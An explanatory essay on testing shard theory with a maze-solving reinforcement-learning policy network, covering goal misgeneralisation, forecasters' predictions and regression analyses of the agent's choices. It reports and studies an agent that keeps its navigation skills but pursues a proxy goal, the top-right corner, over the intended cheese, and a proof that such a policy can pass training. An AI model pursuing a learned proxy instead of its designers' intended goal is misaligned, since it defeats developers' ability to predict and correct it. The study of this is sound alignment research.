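# Testing shard theory's claims about learned behavioural influences in neural networks

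## Shard theory and the maze agent on which it was tested

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how learning from reward shapes what an agent does. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022 as an account of human values, and Turner and others have since applied it to artificial neural networks. Its central claim is that a trained agent has many learned influences on its behaviour, which Pope and Turner call shards, rather than a single goal that explains everything it does. Each shard is strongest in situations like those in which it led to reward in the past.

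The claim matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Developers choose what to reward in training, but they cannot train a system in every situation it will later meet. If the system has one goal, they can predict its behaviour in a new situation by finding out what that goal is. If several influences shape its behaviour, they also need to know which of these the new situation will activate. In 2023, Turner and several colleagues tested the claim on a neural network, a small program that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese.

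### From a sip of juice to a shard

Pope and Turner explain the theory with a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby happens to grab the pouch and drink. The taste of sugar sets off reward circuitry in its brain, and the brain strengthens the computations that were active just before, which registered the pouch, moved the arm and brought the straw to the mouth. Working out which computations to strengthen is called credit assignment. The next time a pouch appears, the same computations fire more readily and the baby is more likely to reach for it. After enough sips, the baby has a set of computations, its juice-shard, that steers it towards juice.

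A shard is a set of learned computations that arose from similar past rewards and that steer behaviour when the context triggers them. A subshard is one contextually activated component of a shard. "If the pouch is in front of me, grab it" is a subshard of the juice-shard, and a routine for turning round to look for the pouch could be another. "Context" here means the inputs that a computation receives inside the brain or network, not the scene outside. If a pouch is under a cushion a foot away from a baby, but nothing in the baby's brain registers juice, the juice-shard stays inactive. A vivid thought of juice might activate it even with no juice nearby.

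David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, follows the same process with a red lollipop to show how a shard can grow. At first the baby has a computation that responds to a bright red disk in the middle of its view by making the baby reach. Each reach that ends in sugar strengthens the computation, so the baby becomes more likely to reach again and get more sugar. Computations can also link up. Suppose the baby cries at random, and the crying brings the lollipop close enough for the red-disk computation to take over. Credit assignment then strengthens the crying along with the eating. The near-reflex has become a two-step behaviour that responds to a wider range of situations.

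Older children and adults also weigh up plans, and Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for them. This is a metaphor, meaning that a shard's activity raises the chance that the person carries out a plan. A simple shard need not plan or hold beliefs of its own. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives an adult example. Someone sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, and the result is a "friendship-shard" that pushes the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby. The same person may also have a juice-shard, and which plan wins depends on how strongly the context triggers each shard.

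Two parts of this account matter most in the later tests. The first is that a shard should be most active in the situations where reward built it up. The second is Pope and Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that this does not guarantee the agent will come to seek reward itself or what its trainers intended.

Turner argues that shard theory's account of babies should also apply to software because brains and artificial neural networks learn in similar ways. Both, he says, start out more or less random and change through many small local updates, driven partly by prediction and partly by reward. He expects contextual influences wherever learning works like that. The argument depends on how alike the two kinds of learning are, which is one reason to look inside a network rather than rely on the analogy.

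Some readers doubted that the 2022 theory offered much to test. Critics complained that "shard" was ill defined, and one commenter thought the theory merely restated what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a network is a bundle of heuristics. Turner answered that people who assume this usually picture shallow statistical rules, whereas he and Pope meant heuristics that chain and interlock to produce intelligence. Later, explaining why he had stopped writing theory, he said that before the maze project he had not empirically confirmed even his basic suspicion that real systems develop several situational shards.

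### What there is to look at inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic involving two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Training adjusts the parameters, which then stay fixed. The network computes its activations from each input, so they change with every new image. Most of the tests in the maze project read or alter activations and leave the parameters unchanged.

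A policy network is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action the agent can take. The mouse has five actions: up, down, left, right and stay put. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a policy network. The agent acts, some of its actions lead to reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make those actions more probable in similar situations. This process is similar enough to the juice example that shard theory applies to the result.

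Networks that process images often use convolutional layers, which slide small filters over a grid of numbers to produce new grids called channels. Because the filters slide across the image, each position in a channel corresponds roughly to a place in the image. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in all. A channel could in principle work like a map, with high numbers wherever a particular object lies.

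All the activations at one layer can be treated as the coordinates of a single point. The arithmetic is the same with 32,768 activations as with two. The maze team's forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, uses the example of an imaginary network with only two activations, which are (1, 3) when the maze contains cheese and (0, 2) when the same maze does not. The difference, (1, 1), is the direction in which the point moves through activation space when cheese is added. A researcher can add such a direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the network is running and observe how the mouse's behaviour changes.

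### The mouse and its training

The maze team used a mouse that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). That paper adapted its maze game from Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate endless new levels. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. Its only reward is +10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, and walls pad the smaller ones to fill the grid. They have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares.

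In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere. In their main experiment, Langosco and colleagues always put it in the top-right corner. They then trained more networks with the cheese placed at random within a top-right region, which they made larger for each successive network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) count fifteen of these networks, with regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the paper that came out of the maze project. They mainly studied the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

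That network has 3.5 million parameters, and its input is a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the whole maze. Its 15 convolutional layers come in three blocks of five. Each block shrinks the grid, so the 64 by 64 pixels have become 16 by 16 activations by the middle of the network. Within each block, the network repeatedly adds the input of a few layers to their output. After the third block, the network splits into two outputs. The actor gives the probabilities of the five actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The network has no memory, so whatever makes the mouse turn left at a junction must come from the current image and the fixed parameters.

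Langosco and colleagues trained their networks with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million time steps. Reward lost 0.1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, which slightly favoured short routes. By the end of such training the mouse reaches the cheese in almost every episode, so too little training does not explain its odd behaviour elsewhere.

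### Goal misgeneralisation

When the cheese is outside the region where it lay in training, the mouse still navigates the maze easily but often passes the cheese and heads for the top right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent bumps into walls or gets stuck. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct, as it was here. The mouse received +10 for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching a corner.

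Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first treats the agent as optimising a reward function, averaging over many candidates for that function, while the second treats it as a "device", a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions without pursuing an aim. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does. The definition worked as intended in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random unless it happened on a familiar route. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so identifying the mouse's "goal" relies on a looser judgement about what the mouse appears to be pursuing.

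Langosco and colleagues argue that the problem can arise only if the training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and if some proxy is correlated with reward in training but not later. In another of their games, CoinRun, the proxy was the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always lay during training. Agents ran to the end and often missed a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. It was harder to remove in the mazes, where the mouse kept using location as a guide even when the cheese's position varied within its region, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

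*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the role of rare cases precise, using a true goal ("go to the cheese") and a proxy goal ("go to the corner"). The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such levels doesn't favour either goal. Let α be the share of training levels that do distinguish the two, and let ε be how far a trained policy's average return may fall below the best possible, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper proves that if α is no greater than ε, some policy meets this training standard and still pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, at the expense of the true goal. The policy can fail every distinguishing level and stay within ε of the best average return. The paper proposes having an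 adversary pick the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. In its experiments, this reduced the problem but did not always remove it.

The theorem shows only that a corner-seeking policy can survive training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave open which policy training will actually produce. Both sets of definitions of goal misgeneralisation suggest that the agent learns a single goal in place of the intended one. But if Pope and Turner's shard theory is right, the mouse may well have picked up both influences, one towards the intended goal and one towards the corner.

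Its training history makes this plausible. For most of a journey through a large maze, the route ran up and to the right wherever in the 5 by 5 region the cheese lay. But in the last few steps, a mouse that made for the exact corner would often have missed the cheese, so reward also strengthened whatever computations turned the mouse towards cheese close by. In the smallest mazes the region covered the entire board, so the corner gave no indication of where the cheese was. With the cheese always in the very corner, as in the 1 by 1 version, these two lessons would have been almost impossible to tell apart.

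Mini and colleagues give more practical reasons for their choice. The network misgeneralises, it is too large for anyone to work out how it functions simply by looking at it, and people can see at a glance what the mouse is doing. Because the mazes have no loops, the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner often split at a single square, the "decision square", and the mouse's move there shows which path it favours. The network also has no memory, so researchers can place the mouse on any square and measure its action probabilities without replaying the journey. However, this is one network in one game, and according to the forum post, the team had not yet examined any of Langosco and colleagues' other networks.

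## Turning the theory into predictions that can fail

Shard theory covers babies, adults and future AI systems, and no single experiment could test all of it. Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, says researchers could already test some of the theory's more confident predictions on existing reinforcement-learning agents. They first had to separate those predictions from the rest of the theory.

### Which claims a network can test

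Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher outside Turner's team, divided the theory into nine theses in December 2022:

1. Agents are well modelled as collections of shards.
2. Most shards care about concepts in the agent's model of the world, rather than raw sensations or reward itself.
3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that past reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent ends up pursuing.
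5. Shards that pursue a goal strategically in every context gradually take control from those that do not.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path its training took and relatively little on the network's architecture.
7. Trainers can reliably shape those values by changing what they reward and when.
8. Goal misgeneralisation is not a separate problem for alignment.
9. The theory is a good account of how human values form.

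Studying the mouse closely can show whether several influences shape its moves (thesis 1), whether they compete (part of thesis 3) and whether it pursues something other than reward (thesis 4). Theses 2 and 5 concern agents that model the world and act strategically, and nobody had shown that the mouse does either. Testing theses 6 and 7 requires many training runs. Chan pointed to four small networks that learned the same kind of addition from the same data but started from different random parameters and solved it with different sets of internal frequencies. If the starting point matters that much, studying one mouse cannot show how reliably a reward schedule produces a given influence.

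Thesis 8 is a judgement about how to organise alignment research, and thesis 9 is a matter for neuroscience and genetics. Critics of thesis 9 object that many human values are partly heritable, a claim that maze experiments cannot test. Chan recommended looking for shards in small agents, such as those of Langosco and colleagues.

Another breakdown of the theory, into "atomic claims", begins with several that do not involve shards. One is that the whole course of training, not just the reward function, determines how an agent behaves. The mouse's trips to the corner support that claim, but they would support it equally if the mouse had a single goal.

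The claims about shards build on one another, starting with the definition of a shard, which no test can refute. The first testable claim is that shards are inactive most of the time and largely independent, and that each adds to the scores of the possible actions. More ambitious claims are that shards use a world model to settle on coherent plans, and that late in training they may negotiate until the agent acts on one consistent ranking of outcomes. Researchers cannot observe this negotiation in a network with no memory, but they can use the network's activations to test whether separate influences exist, whether context determines their strength, and whether one can be changed without disturbing the rest.

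*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) suggests that circuits activate according to how similar the current state is to states that led to reward, then compete through a function such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Suppose that at a decision square the mouse can only go left to the cheese or right to the corner. A cheese influence adds 2 to the score for left, and a corner influence adds 1 to the score for right. The probability of going left is then e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If the cheese is in a less familiar place and its influence adds only 0.2, the probability falls to 31%. With no cheese influence, it is 27%.

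The corner influence is the same in all three cases, but the probability of heading for the corner rises from 27% to 69% and then 73%. So a network can head for the corner more often without having a stronger corner influence. The arithmetic itself is not evidence for shards, because anyone can split a network's scores into two numbers that add up to the total. The claim has content only if the two numbers come from separate computations, so that altering one computation doesn't change the other's contribution.

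### What rival accounts expect

At least three other accounts could explain the mouse's behaviour. It might have one misgeneralised goal, to reach the top-right corner. It might follow shallow rules, such as "go up or right if there is no wall" and "step onto cheese in the next square". Or it might be a planner that ranks every outcome on a single scale and works out a route to the best one.

If several influences steer the mouse, moving the cheese should change the mouse's choice at the decision square, and the mouse should still favour the corner when the cheese is far away. If the cheese's position made no difference, as the corner-only account predicts, that would count against shard theory. But evidence of both influences would not refute the other two accounts, because a planner can value both cheese and corners, and a bundle of rules can contain rules for each.

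Context dependence is harder to explain with a planner. If cheese is three squares away in a straight line but behind a wall, so that the route to it takes twenty steps, a planner that weighs rewards against delay should treat it like any other cheese twenty steps away. An influence triggered by the sight of nearby cheese could be much stronger here than for other cheese at the same travel distance. It would count against shard theory if the influence had the same strength everywhere, or if its strength varied with something unrelated to past reward.

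Shard theory is hard to test because it does not specify which similarity to past reward matters. Turner predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right region and search for cheese once there, because training had reinforced cheese-seeking most strongly in that region. Pope summarised the results differently on the podcast AXRP in June 2023, saying that the mouse goes to the cheese if it is nearby and otherwise goes to the upper right of the area it is in. He called this consistent with shard theory so far. Both descriptions fit the training history, since the cheese was always near the corner and, by the end of every successful run, near the mouse. A tester has to choose between them before seeing the data, because otherwise either result will look like a success for the theory.

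If the two influences are separable, suppressing one should leave the other and the mouse's navigation largely intact. Separability would be in doubt if every edit that reduced cheese-seeking also impaired the mouse's navigation. A planner might pass this test too, because it could store its objective separately from its route-finding. If the network had learned shallow rules, an edit would probably change one kind of move in some places rather than redirect a whole journey. Turner's version of shard theory goes further than a split between two goals, since he expected each goal to consist of subshards that researchers could manipulate separately.

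### The questions the maze team published

In early 2023, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, posted a list of questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and its members had recorded their own predictions along the way. Turner invited outsiders to record theirs before he released the results. He promised to release the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

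For the broadest question, forecasters had to divide 100% between three possibilities. The network might plan in pursuit of a single "mesa-objective" (a goal it acquired in training), have several contextually activated goals, or have "something else weirder". A related question was whether the team would conclude that the policy combined at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other the top-right corner.

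Another question was whether the mouse's influences are "roughly disjoint" from its other abilities. Turner used the phrase to mean that researchers could change where the mouse was trying to go without affecting its general ability to solve mazes.

The model-editing question set numerical thresholds for separability. It was about how likely the team was to edit activations in mazes with a decision square so that the mouse got the cheese 50, 70, 90 or 99% less often, while reducing the rate of reaching the corner by no more than 25%. These reductions are relative to the original rates. Suppose the unedited mouse reaches the corner in 50% of these mazes and the cheese in 40%. The corner rate must then stay at or above 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%. The cheese rate must fall to 20% for a 50% cut, 12% for a 70% cut, 4% for a 90% cut and 0.4% for a 99% cut. A rate of 0.4% is one maze in 250, so a trial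 on a hundred mazes could not reliably distinguish a 99% cut from a complete one.

This threshold is more lenient than it looks, because an edit could meet the 90% target even if the mouse then reached the corner in 37.5% of mazes, the cheese in 4% and neither in the other 58.5%. An edit that removed only the influence of the cheese should raise the corner rate, since many of the mice that used to turn off towards the cheese should carry on to the corner. A stricter test would also limit how often the mouse reaches neither.

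Turner excluded the trivial edit of replacing a layer's activations with those from the same maze when the cheese is in the top-right corner. One forecaster thought this edit raised the interesting problem, which is to find the smallest set of activations that needs replacing.

Other questions were about what the network represents. Turner asked whether a linear probe, a simple model trained to read a fact from activations, could recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy about halfway through the network. Success would show that the network contains this information, but not that the mouse uses it. Pope said on AXRP that language models can represent whether one sentence logically implies another, but that a model further trained to classify such pairs may ignore that representation and rely on how many words the sentences share.

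Turner also asked how often the actor's most probable move leads to the state that the critic values most. If the mouse simply pursued the reward that its critic expects, the actor and critic should nearly always agree. Agreement would not prove that the mouse does this, however, because both could have learned to overvalue the corner from training with the cheese always near it.

An appendix separated straight-line distance from the number of steps, for the cheese and for several other landmarks. It also raised the possibility that the number of steps might matter only because longer routes give the mouse more chances to make a wrong move. The mouse picks each move at random according to its action probabilities. If it makes the right move 95% of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes a five-step route 77% of the time and a twenty-step route 36% of the time, even if its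 attraction to cheese is constant. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner later found strong evidence for two of the four maze properties the team had singled out and weak evidence for a third, and found that the fourth was a statistical artefact.

### What the forecasters answered

Readers posted forecasts below TurnTrout's questions. Five of them answered at least part of the three-way question. The letters are only labels, and the figures are percentages.

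| Forecaster | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something stranger | Team will conclude there are two sub-policies | Influences roughly disjoint from abilities | Cheese-getting cut by 50 / 70 / 90 / 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 25 | no figures |
| B | 0.5 | no figure | 99 | no figure | about 12 | 92 / 85 / 70 / 55 |
| C | 10 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 | no figures |
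| D | 10 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 85 / 80 / 66 / 60 |
| E | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85 | 80 | 90 / 80 / 50 / 25 |

Four of the five gave a single objective a probability of 10% or less, but only C thought several contextual goals, as shard theory predicts, were more likely than not. A, B and D favoured something stranger. A thought several goals were plausible but expected networks to be messy, and doubted that people would find a clean structure even if one existed.

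This sample is too small and uneven for its average to represent what the field expected in 2023. A had talked to the team about its results and tried to answer as if that had not happened. E had been studying the agent from another Procgen game and appears to have answered later than the others.

The answers are more useful for exposing weaknesses in the questions. E gave 80% to a single objective and 85% to the team concluding that there were two sub-policies, so E must have given at least 65% to both being true. Either E expected the team to be wrong, or E saw no conflict between one objective and two sub-policies, since a planner could have one routine for reaching the corner and another for finding cheese. D gave 60% to two sub-policies but only 20% to several contextual goals. So even finding that the mouse has both a cheese-seeking and a corner-seeking part would not have settled the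 three-way question for these forecasters.

The question about sub-policies also left the team to judge the outcome, because the answer depended on what they would conclude. B entered "conclude what you want" instead of a number. A better question would have specified a measurement and a threshold, as the editing question did.

Forecasts on disjointness ranged from about 12% to 80%. B's low figure applied to anything "more nontrivial than editing where it perceives the cheese". If an edit makes the network register cheese in a different square, the mouse may well go there, but it might do the same if someone moved the cheese in the image. B's qualification is important because such an edit changes the mouse's information without showing whether what it seeks is separate from its ability to navigate.

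Three people gave figures for editing, and they put the chance of a 90% cut at between 50% and 70%. Success would have been mildly informative at best, because sceptics of contextual goals also expected it. D, for example, gave contextual goals a 20% chance and a 90% cut a 66% chance. Failure to reach even a 50% cut, the easiest level, would have been more surprising, because all three gave that cut at least an 85% chance.

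Some forecasters proposed their own tests. One suggested a large maze with two long branches that both end in the top-right region. The experimenter would move the cheese from one branch to the other and see whether the mouse takes a different branch at the fork. A mouse that follows only local rules should ignore the move until it gets close to the cheese, while a competent planner should respond at once. Shard theory allows either result because it does not specify how far ahead the cheese can be and still influence the mouse's choice. The test would therefore be better at distinguishing the two rival explanations than at testing shard theory.

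One reader asked whether the team had also written down what it would expect if its assumptions were true and what it would expect if they were false. The reader pointed out that a list of bare predictions lets people explain away a miss and keep the assumptions they like best. For the mouse, one conditional prediction might be that if past reward determines context, cheese near the corner will attract it more than equally distant cheese elsewhere. If there is no such difference, the tester gives up that account of context instead of looking for another kind of similarity.

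### Whether a shard can explain anything

Some critics doubted that any such list could show the theory itself to be false. Fabien Roger compared its account of how values form with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which has a component for estimating the value of a position. To him, shard theory seemed to replace that component with a collection of shards, without predicting anything that "it is a neural network" would not. Chan complained that there was no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given agent. Another critic could not tell whether the theory ruled out even a set of smaller agents, each with its own utility function, that take turns depending on the context.

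The lack of a mechanistic definition of a shard matters by interpretability's own standards. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are about the model, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes through its mechanism and can be shown false. "The mouse went to the cheese because of its cheese-shard" meets none of these requirements until someone specifies which activations make up the shard and what will happen when they change.

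Turner replied that a shard cannot be invoked to explain just any action, because it should be active in contexts like those where earlier rewards strengthened it. He pointed to experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Past rewards for deferring to authority can account for that, he argued, but it would count against the theory if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. He accepted that the definitions needed more precision and said that calling the work a "theory" may have been a mistake, since it did not yet make precise predictions. But he maintained that others could grade a forecast about where the mouse would go, even if the reasoning behind it was informal.

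The theory leaves a great deal open. Turner acknowledged that a person could end up with many different arrangements of shards, given a suitable history of rewards and beliefs. Pope told AXRP that the theory cannot rule out evil values, because some humans are evil. The theory instead restricts which influences can result from a given history. This is a weak restriction for a human adult, because nobody has a full record of the rewards. If a person is unusually deferential around chihuahuas, a defender of the theory can always suppose a childhood that would explain it.

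A training history is much harder to invent for the mouse, because Langosco and colleagues specified the reward, the range of mazes and the region where the cheese could appear. They also trained other networks with smaller and larger regions. If Turner's reply is right, cheese far from the corner should tend to have a stronger influence as the region grows, because reward will have followed cheese-seeking in more places. A network that had only ever found cheese in the exact corner but sought it just as strongly everywhere else would contradict this prediction, as the maze equivalent of deference to chihuahuas.

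## Measuring whether choices depend on context

Shard theory predicts that the mouse's choices will vary with its situation in a way that reflects its history of reward. A tester can check this from behaviour alone. The tester finds situations in which two influences favour different moves, records the agent's choice in each, and fits a statistical model that predicts the choice from features of the situation. The tester then checks whether the model's estimates stay about the same when the data or the list of features changes. The maze team followed these steps twice in 2023.

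### Choosing mazes that force a choice

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, a mouse drawn to either will take the same path, so we can't tell from its moves which one attracts it. At a decision square, the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and the mouse must choose between them. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept only the mazes with a decision square. They also dropped those with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, since they wanted to know how the mouse behaves outside its training conditions. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

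Langosco and colleagues had screened their runs in a similar way when they tested a choice between colour and shape. They trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. They excluded runs in which the mouse had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the remaining runs, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

A single run is noisy because the mouse samples each move from its action probabilities. Ulisse Mini proposed plotting the probabilities themselves. A program places the mouse on every open square in turn, runs the network and draws an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus the probability of moving down. If the mouse goes right with probability 0.7, left with 0.1, up with 0.03 and down with 0.07, and otherwise stays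 put, the arrow is (0.6, −0.04), which points almost directly right.

These vector-field plots show where the mouse tends to go from each square in the maze. The arrows typically lead to the cheese from nearby squares and towards the top right from elsewhere. Each arrow reduces five probabilities to two numbers, so a missing arrow may mean that the mouse stays put or that it is equally likely to go left and right. At a decision square, it is safer to read the probability of the first step towards the cheese directly.

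An agent can also reach an object without being drawn to it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which repeated the line-and-gem test in 5 by 5 mazes without dead ends, found that even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out. The paper therefore plots an agent's preference between the objects against its ability to reach them. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a player that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than such a player would, so the coin had some influence on an agent that appeared to ignore it. A tester could set the same baseline for the mouse by erasing the cheese from the image and counting how often the mouse still passes through the square where the cheese was.

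The opposite mistake is to interpret incompetence as a preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues guarded against this by also scoring their agents on the proxy goal, a score they never used in training. Agents that earned little true reward still did well on the proxy, so they had not simply lost the ability to navigate.

### Predicting the choice with logistic regression

The maze team got its candidate features from watching videos of the mouse. Three things seemed to matter: how close the decision square was to the cheese, how close it was to the top-right corner, and how close the cheese was to that corner. To weigh them, the team used logistic regression, which turns a list of features into a probability. The model multiplies each feature x by a coefficient b and adds an intercept:

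z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of reaching the cheese divided by the probability of not reaching it. A negative coefficient on a distance means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is greater and the other features stay the same. The coefficients are fitted to make the recorded outcomes probable, with a penalty on their total size. This "ℓ1" penalty pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to exactly zero.

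In their first analysis, published on a forum in March 2023, Mini and colleagues fitted the model on 8,000 mazes and tested it on another 2,000. They began with every reasonable measure of the three kinds of closeness and kept the four features whose removal reduced accuracy. With those four, the model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3% of the test mazes, compared with 69.1% for always predicting that it would. The table compares these results with those of the stricter analysis that followed.

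| | First analysis | Stricter analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | −2.786 | −1.405 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −1.084 | −0.577 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.623 | −0.516 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to top-right 5 by 5 region | +1.326 | dropped |
| Accuracy of the model | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy of always predicting cheese | 69.1% | 71.4% |

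The distance between the cheese and the corner has the largest coefficient in both analyses. Two mazes in the forum post illustrate its effect. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese on the right-hand side. In the other, it ignores cheese that is only two squares away, near its starting point.

Only the positive coefficient surprised the team. They had expected cheese-seeking to be more likely when the decision square was near the corner, because the situation would look more like training. According to the regression, it was more likely when the decision square was far from the corner.

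### Telling correlated distances apart

Dan Braun, a reader of the forum post, warned that when features are correlated, a problem known as collinearity, even the sign of a regression coefficient may be misleading. If two distances always rose and fell together, the data could not show which influenced the mouse. The regression might give one a large negative coefficient and the other a large positive one, and still predict well because the errors cancel.

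The variance inflation factor measures how much a feature's correlation with the other features increases the uncertainty of its coefficient. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variation that can be predicted from the other features. In the mazes with decision squares, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the straight-line distance between them. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.785 and a factor of about 4.65, close to the published values of 4.64 and 4.66. A coefficient's uncertainty grows with the square root of the factor, so it is a little over twice what it would be if the features were unrelated. A factor above 4 is a common warning sign. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of only 1.05 in the three-feature model.

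Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner addressed Braun's concern in a follow-up post, and Mini and colleagues included the analysis in their paper. They started with eleven features. Ten were the distances between five pairs of landmarks, measured both in steps and in a straight line, and the eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the game grid. They first tried each feature alone. Six did better than always predicting cheese, and all six had negative coefficients. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5 by 5 region, which was 77.5% accurate.

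They then put the six into one regression, which reached 84.1%. Some of these features were nearly duplicates. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the 5 by 5 region each had a variance inflation factor of about 108. Several coefficients also changed sign. For instance, the coefficient for the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square was negative when that feature was used alone, but +1.142 in the combined regression. Only three features kept their sign across 2,000 random divisions of the data into training and validation mazes, and these made up the final model.

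The post and the paper report slightly different results for this check. For the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, the post gives a coefficient of −0.523 in the six-feature regression, while the paper gives +0.523. The paper's figure is probably a misprint, because its text lists this feature among those that never changed sign, and the post gives −0.515 in a similar regression. For the team's regressions on 200 random subsets of the features, the paper reports no sign changes among the final three features, but the post reports that the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times.

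The distance from the decision square to the top-right region did not reliably predict whether the agent would go to the cheese. Used alone, it gave an accuracy of 70.8%, slightly worse than always predicting cheese, and its coefficient was negative. The coefficient became positive only when other distances were included, and Grietzer and Turner judged it a statistical artefact. One reader of the original post had suggested a simpler explanation, that a longer walk to the corner makes the corner less attractive, so the agent is more likely to choose the cheese.

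The change of sign does not refute that explanation. When the decision square is far from the corner, it is likely to be far from the cheese too, which makes the network less likely to seek the cheese. This could hide a real effect in the other direction until the regression accounts for the cheese's position. Editing a maze by hand to lengthen only the route to the corner would be a better test than another regression.

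### From coefficients to a probability

Anyone who wants to turn the published coefficients into a prediction needs to know the units of the features, which neither the post nor the paper states. Suppose they were maze squares. The team had dropped every maze with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so the cheese was always at least 5 squares from the corner. In the most favourable case it would also be one step from the decision square, which gives

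z = 1.355 − (1.405 × 5) − (0.577 × 1) − (0.516 × 1) = −6.76

or a probability of about 0.1%. The mouse actually reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so the team must have rescaled the distances. The usual way is to standardise them, which means subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. The intercept fits this reading. A maze with average values for all three distances would have z = 1.355 and a probability of 79%, which is plausible given the overall rate.

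If the features were standardised, moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner than average, with the other distances at their averages, lowers the probability to 49% (z = 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05). Moving it one standard deviation closer than average raises the probability to 94%. If all three distances are one standard deviation above average, the probability is 24%.

The same change in the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, with the number of steps held at its average, lowers the probability from 79% to 70%. Few random mazes have this combination of distances, because the two are closely correlated. Mini and colleagues advise against relying on the size of any coefficient and put more weight on whether its sign is stable.

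The model predicts wrongly in 17.6% of mazes, whereas always predicting cheese would be wrong in 28.6%. Even a perfect account of the mouse's influences would leave some errors, since the mouse acts partly at random. But three distances are enough to show that the mouse's odds of choosing the cheese over the corner vary between mazes.

### Why straight-line distance matters

The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese, after controlling for the number of steps, bears most directly on shard theory. A planner that discounts future reward would respond to the number of steps but not to straight-line distance. At the discount rate used in training, even the number of steps should hardly matter, since a reward of 10 is worth 9.95 at five steps and 9.80 at twenty.

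Shard theory gives a reason for the effect. Reward strengthened the cheese-seeking computations mostly on images that showed the mouse and the cheese near each other. A similar image should activate those computations again, even if a wall makes the route long. Checking for this effect was the only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project began.

But other people expected the effect without relying on shard theory. Among those who answered TurnTrout's questions, forecaster A thought straight-line distance to the cheese would matter and path distance would not. Forecaster D put a 70% chance on the straight-line effect but only 20% on the mouse having several contextual goals. Convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, so a network built from them may respond most to nearby objects however it was rewarded. The effect is therefore stronger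 evidence against a simple discounting planner than for shard theory in particular.

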